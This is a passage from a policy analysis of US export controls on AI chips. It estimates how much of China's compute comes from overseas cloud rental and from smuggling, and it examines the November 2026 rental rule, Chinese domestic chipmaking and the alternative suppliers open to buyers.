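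| Rented abroad | Generally legal | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The rental figure comes from a list of known or reported clusters, each with a range of possible sizes, and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, but none would say, which made legal rental almost as hard to count as smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%, close to the 58% in ChinaTalk's figures.

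A companion article by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino reached the same total of 2.8 million by a different method. He estimated how much compute China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and training need, and assumed that 20% of installed chips are working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%. The match could easily be luck, as Corvino suggests.

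Chinese companies seem able to use rented overseas chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubted this in April because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the Financial Times had already reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models overseas. The delay matters little because, during training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same building.

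ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute, but a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. That third came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's April estimate was over a third of total compute, but it changed its model between the two estimates, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies were renting less. Capacity at sites in Johor and nearby Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

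Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes the visible part of the trade easy to inspect, but it may also mean that Epoch AI tracks large sites much better than small ones.

### The Institute for Progress forecast

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a study in October 2026 that became the main source for claims about China's dependence on rental. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that it expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. Rental would then supply:

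2.8 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 32%

This is the often-quoted "third of China's compute", a forecast for the end of 2027 that assumed the trend before the November rule would continue. For 2026, the study put rental at about 24% of China's compute and smuggled chips at about 22%, according to 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, an article in the Korean outlet iNews24. The institute wanted tighter limits on rental, which a high forecast helps justify, but its estimate for 2026 is no higher than ChinaTalk's.

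Its figure for smuggling is also closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, were about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If ChinaTalk's million rented H100-equivalents were added to the total, the smuggled share would be about 23%.

### Displacement through both channels

The displacement rate for the controls as a whole depends on what China would have bought without them, so the next table shows the rate under three assumptions. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and China had legally imported 0.46 million of them. If China would otherwise have bought 20%, or 4 million, for example, the controls stopped 3.54 million in legal imports. The ranges in the table come from the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ChinaTalk's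 rental estimate.

| China's share without controls | Purchases stopped | Reappeared as smuggling (illegal) | Reappeared as rental (legal then) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.54 million | 43% (19–104%) | 67% (39–117%) |
| 20% | 3.54 million | 19% (8–45%) | 29% (17–51%) |
| 30% | 5.54 million | 12% (5–29%) | 19% (11–32%) |

A share of 10% seems low for a country with several of the world's leading AI developers. If the share would have been 20% or more, smuggling replaced less than half of the blocked purchases, even at the top of Epoch AI's range. Smuggling and rental together replaced about half of them, based on the central estimates.

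The rental column probably overstates displacement. Chinese companies would have rented some capacity abroad anyway, for example to serve foreign users, and ChinaTalk made its estimate a few months after the end of 2025. The table also leaves out buyers who switched to Chinese chips. Still, the legal channel appears to have been at least as large as the illegal one, and stricter policing of smugglers would have left it open.

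### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule that closed much of this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare behaviour before and after, but any change in the market that month could have come from the rule, the Megaspeed scandal or Nvidia's own actions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the scandal days before the rule appeared, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Nvidia also told suppliers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 정 relays.

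The first reaction was in financing, where bankers were reportedly reassessing plans to fund Nvidia chips that the Singaporean company Aolani Cloud would rent to ByteDance. The Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times, relies on one unnamed person and doesn't say that the bankers had withdrawn. The Emirati company DAMAC, which has reportedly supplied Nvidia computing infrastructure to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. These decisions affect data centres that would have opened months or years later, so they are evidence about future capacity but provide little evidence of how many chips Chinese companies were using in December.

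Operators with chips already installed began looking for other tenants. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Ronit Jain, head of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, says that Asian providers who had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American ones. His company's index for renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November:

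(7.72 − 7.19) ÷ 7.72 ≈ 7%

If Chinese tenants had all moved to other operators, total demand would have stayed the same and the average price should not have dropped. A fall in price would therefore suggest that some tenants had not found replacements, provided the rule caused the fall. Spare capacity in Asia suggests the same.

But the price had already been falling in October, before the rule, and it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Liquid Compute tracks a decent sample of more than 200 data-centre companies, but it is one start-up that is building an exchange for compute and benefits from attention to its prices. A single index also can't distinguish a glut in Johor from a shortage in Virginia. Regional prices for several months before and after the rule would be much better evidence.

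Chinese developers complained of shortages too. According to 정, Reuters reported that Zhipu was struggling to develop a model planned for November, and that Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas compute. From mid-November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read. But developers were already short of compute before the rule. Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions in July and limited usage again in October. The rule had also been in force for only about a week when these reports appeared, so it is unlikely to explain Zhipu's trouble with a model due the same month.

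### Where the rented compute could go next

The rule gives existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so many Chinese tenants can keep using the machines they rent until then. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will review each one individually. Until it decides some of them, nobody can say how much rental the rule stops, or calculate what share of that rental moves to less monitored suppliers.

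In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of rented compute. The exemption for recommender systems could make that difficult. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. Video platforms need a great deal of compute for recommendations, so BIS may find it hard to tell how much of the company's capacity qualifies for the exemption.

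Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that some Chinese companies were already exploring the use of data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently rent them under its own name, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. In Europe the threshold applies, and hiding the parent company to stay below it would be evasion. The insiders considered such arrangements risky and said that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. Because the reports describe companies exploring options, not signing contracts, they show an intention to move but no measurable displacement yet.

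Smuggling could absorb some of the demand, but probably not all of it soon. If the rule stopped half of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large rented clusters, smugglers would need to bring in an extra 600,000 to replace them, which is more than Epoch AI thinks they smuggled in all of 2025. The Wall Street Journal's sources say China has several large clusters of smuggled chips, including some Blackwells, but these are far from enough for training.

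The rule might make smuggling easier in one way. An operator in Johor that loses its Chinese tenants and can't find American ones will own thousands of chips that are worth more in China than in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has admitted that officials don't know who imports such chips, so they have no list of owners to check them against. For now, detecting chips that leave would depend on a few people. The US government plans to increase its export-control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them.

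That possibility lends some support to an argument against regulating rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the view that unregulated cloud access lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing. Officials can question the owner of a chip in a Johor data centre, but not the owner of a chip smuggled into Shenzhen. This visibility was mostly theoretical, though, because the cloud companies didn't have to report their Chinese customers and wouldn't discuss them when ChinaTalk asked.

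## Whether less monitored suppliers can meet the demand

Chinese companies will have to replace about 600,000 H100-equivalents if the November rule stops half of their rentals in large overseas clusters. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips, but the Chinese companies will find it much harder to replace Nvidia.

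### How many chips China can make

The nearest alternative is a Chinese chip. Tom's Hardware relays the Financial Times' figures for expected output in 2026:

| Maker | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.6 million |
| Alibaba (through its T-Head unit) and Baidu | About 1 million together |
| Cambricon | 300,000 |
| All others, including Tencent-backed Enflame | Up to about 600,000 |
| Total | Up to 3.5 million |

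I calculated the row for other makers by subtraction. Chinese demand is well over 5 million chips, so buyers already had too few before the November rule.

Most of these chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article in Russian, gives the speed of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR as 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If it performs half as many 8-bit operations, as is usual, then:

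1,784 ÷ 2 = 892 trillion 8-bit operations per second

892 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.45 H100-equivalents

If the average Chinese chip were about 46% as fast as an H100, 3.5 million of them would supply about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of estimated world sales for 2026. The average speed is uncertain, but even at 70% of an H100, they would supply only about 2.5 million.

Replacing 600,000 rented H100-equivalents would take about 1.3 million more of these chips. Chinese foundries would have to make most of them, and might also have to replace the roughly 1 million of this year's 3.5 million chips that apparently come from foundries abroad. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and was steering the designers towards much older manufacturing processes. If all foreign production stopped, Chinese foundries would have to raise their output from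 2.5 million chips to 4.8 million. SMIC, the largest of them, has struggled to expand, and US controls limit the machines that China's chipmakers can buy.

Memory is another limit. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Huawei now uses its own memory in the Ascend 950DT, the version for training. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes, slightly more than Nvidia's H200. If it is no faster than the 950PR, Huawei needs more than twice as much of this scarce memory as Nvidia for the same computing speed.

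Huawei has put many of its newest chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. The centre is one of the largest in China but has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

Prices suggest that smugglers and Chinese chipmakers cannot easily supply what buyers want. A B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October. Competition would have narrowed that gap if these suppliers could easily meet demand.

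### Whether Chinese chips can train a frontier model

Accounts differ on how far DeepSeek has got in training its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips. The Wall Street Journal's sources said in November that training was under way. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes only a plan, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, suggests the full run is still to come. All three could be right if DeepSeek has started with small trial runs.

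Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, a lighter DeepSeek model, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. A Huawei-led team also claims to have used 1,000 older Ascend chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training adjusts an already trained model and usually takes far less compute than the original training.

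DeepSeek reports that the 950DT reached 99.8% of its theoretical speed at multiplying matrices in some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化* (2026). This is impressive because matrix multiplication is most of the work in training. But a long training run also depends on how quickly thousands of chips exchange results and how often they fail, which the test doesn't measure.

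Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* cites a Huawei researcher who called Huawei's own platform unstable and difficult to use. DeepSeek's new tools imitate its existing tools for Nvidia chips, so that engineers have less to rewrite. But the new tools run only on Huawei's Ascend 950 series, which few developers have.

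Alibaba offers better evidence that training on Chinese chips is possible. It told investors on 19 November that it was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. Companies have reason to be careful about what they tell investors, although Alibaba could still be doing some of the training on other hardware.

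Chinese chips are already good enough for inference. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek is serving a model to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. The company says each card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour. Using Chinese chips for inference also helps with training indirectly, because it frees a company's Nvidia chips for training runs.

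### The 2027 budgets

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing four unnamed people, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. The Straits Times published the report as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Huawei would remain its largest Chinese supplier, and it might spend more with Enflame. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head. ByteDance would put more into its own chips while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much to move.

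This is the best evidence so far for the claim that controls send money to rival chipmakers. But that money may not increase the supply of compute. If Tencent spends another 15 billion yuan on Chinese chips while every Chinese chip already has a buyer, it will mostly get chips that would have gone to another Chinese company, or pay more for chips it would have bought anyway. The chipmakers earn more either way and can invest the extra money in new production lines, but those take years to build.

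According to three of the sources, total spending by Chinese cloud providers is also expected to slow, and according to one, Tencent is expected to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. So the companies seem to be cancelling some of the blocked purchases instead of moving them.

### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

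Showing that US controls caused this shift requires separating their effect from that of pressure from the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to want companies to buy Chinese chips. The January 2026 rule that opened a path for H200 sales helps separate the two, because it relaxed the US restriction while the Chinese government kept up its pressure.

The rule's many conditions would have made an H200 sold under it one of the best documented AI chips in China. According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers needed. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of each shipment. The Chinese recipient had to screen its remote users, and the application had to list any remote users from China and several other countries.

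Chinese companies wanted the chips, but few arrived.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers sought US licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large companies had received by November | About 10,000 each |

*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports the first two figures, which cover Nvidia and AMD chips together and come from records that a House committee released in November. The other figures cover only H200s and come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. If "several" means five companies, they had received about 50,000 chips, or 6% of the number approved.

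Washington also limited sales. It approved about a quarter of the chips that sellers applied to ship, and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba was cleared for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. But most of the approved chips did not enter China. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Beijing's own import licences came in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

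Two sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, such sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the sources overestimated the stockpile. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without explaining why.

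US controls do not explain well why companies buy Chinese-made chips to install in mainland China. Buyers were willing to pay about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server on the unofficial market, and the Chinese government kept most of the legal supply out.

Beijing seems to have tolerated renting compute abroad, however, since it told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The November rule therefore probably caused at least part of the budget shift. The timing fits, as Reuters reported the shift 16 days after BIS announced the rule. Nvidia's own limit on Chinese tenants and its decision to stop H200 shipments probably also contributed.

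None of this settles whether earlier American controls made Beijing more determined. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first US limits on AI chips, so its policy did not begin with those limits. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, thought tighter limits could still speed up chip development by making companies take it more seriously. Both could be right, because a government with a long-standing plan can carry it out faster once its companies have no better option.

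### Desktop cards in place of accelerators

Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia chips that are too weak to need a licence. They bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026, and have ordered far more of the RTX Pro 5500, a desktop card that Nvidia announced in September. The Financial Times put orders at over 6 million, and The Information later reported over 10 million. Nvidia reportedly plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years. Some customers are probably ordering more than they need because they expect to receive only a fraction of their order.

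| | RTX Pro 5500 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

At about $11,000 each, the cards are a reasonable choice for inference, where speed often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Six million of them have as much memory bandwidth as 1.75 million H200s. Matching the bandwidth of one H200 takes 3.4 cards, which cost about $38,000. In mainland China, an eight-chip H200 server costs more than $900,000, or about $112,000 per chip. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the cards, because the H200 price includes a server and the card price does not.

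Training is harder because the cards lack NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's accelerators. ByteDance and others found in early tests that large numbers of the cards can pretrain small models. Nvidia was developing a rack for 256 cards, but has put it on hold while it waits for guidance from both governments. Deliveries of the card should start in early 2027, and Beijing may not let companies buy it in bulk.

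If Beijing allows it, these cards could become the largest legal source of new Nvidia compute in China. American officials would know little about how buyers use them, because Nvidia's sales records show the first buyer of each card but not how many cards end up in one cluster.

### Buyers without a government behind them

A start-up in Paris or a university in Brazil can't count on Huawei, which can't supply all its customers in China. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. A company like the Paris start-up has little reason to avoid Nvidia under current rules. It might want to avoid Nvidia if governments everywhere began to register or license large purchases, and it could then choose from several smaller suppliers.

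Buyers could turn to used accelerators. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year before 2024, as they have since, companies had sold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2022 (20 million ÷ 2.5³). If owners sold every chip once it was four years old, those 1.3 million would be the whole second-hand supply at the end of 2026, less than 3% of all the compute sold by then. In practice owners will sell much less, because high rental prices make old chips worth keeping. By the end of 2028, however, the chips at least four years old will include everything sold up to the end of 2024, or about 8 million H100-equivalents.

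According to Nvidia's specifications, the buyer would need about 2,400 used A100s, the company's main accelerator of 2020, to match the TPP of 758 H100s. A broker might find a few dozen in a week, but finding 2,400 that work well together could take months.

Gaming cards are easier to get, and most shops don't ask what they are for. They are well suited to running a model that somebody else has trained. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so ten RTX Pro 5500 cards could just hold it:

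1.6 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 800 GB

800 ÷ 84 ≈ 9.5 cards

With a few more for working memory, the cards would cost about $130,000. No purchase threshold discussed so far would cover such a buyer.

Small cloud companies can supply more. Owners other than the five largest held about 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents. They include AI developers, governments and Chinese companies, so cloud providers that barely check their customers have only a fraction of this compute. But if those providers had 1% of it, they would have 58,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 77 clusters of 750. A customer could start within days if the provider had machines free. Nvidia has made this harder in Asia, where its new list of approved buyers is less than half as long as the old one.

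On peer-to-peer markets, owners of spare graphics cards rent them to strangers through a website. Renters can start within minutes, and the card's owner may know nothing about them. The size of these markets is hard to judge from the operators' counts, since a listed machine may be busy, switched off or fake. The markets suit small jobs. To match the theoretical performance of 758 H100s, a renter would need about 2,300 RTX 4090s, which are common gaming cards, in perhaps a thousand homes. Splitting a training run among those homes would waste far more compute than splitting it among the larger sites that Rahman simulated.

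### Which buyers each supplier could serve

The delays in this table are rough judgements, and the quantities use the estimates above.

| Supplier | Buyers it could serve | Scale | Delay | Who can see the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers | Large Chinese companies | 1–2.5 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly all taken | A year or more for extra chips | Beijing; outsiders see only the largest sites |
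| Licensed H200s | Companies Beijing approves | Tens of thousands of chips so far | Unknown, since Nvidia has stopped | Both governments and Nvidia |
| Export-compliant desktop cards | Chinese companies, mainly for inference | Up to 6 million cards in one to two years | From early 2027 | Nvidia, at the first sale |
| Used accelerators | Small companies and laboratories | At most 1.3 million H100-equivalents now | Weeks to months | The broker, if anyone |
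| Small clouds | Companies that need up to a few thousand chips | Perhaps tens of thousands of H100-equivalents | Days | The cloud company |
| Peer-to-peer markets | Individuals and small groups | Dozens of cards per job | Minutes | The website, in part |

Someone who wants a few hundred H100-equivalents can probably get them from a less monitored supplier within weeks. Many small buyers could therefore switch to these suppliers, although few of them could train a frontier model with the chips they got.

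A private developer that wants 100,000 accelerators has almost no way to get them from less monitored suppliers. That is more than the whole assumed stock of the careless clouds, and around 8% of the largest possible second-hand supply. If a licensing rule applied to all new accelerators outside China, the developer would probably have to accept the rule or give up the project.

Large Chinese companies are in between. Their government wants them to succeed, and domestic chipmakers can supply part of what they need, but they can't replace much rented Nvidia compute in 2027 without taking chips from one another. Their position could improve after that. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029. These chips will still trail Nvidia's best, according to the two companies' published specifications, so the number of chips that Chinese foundries can make will matter more than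 any one chip's design.
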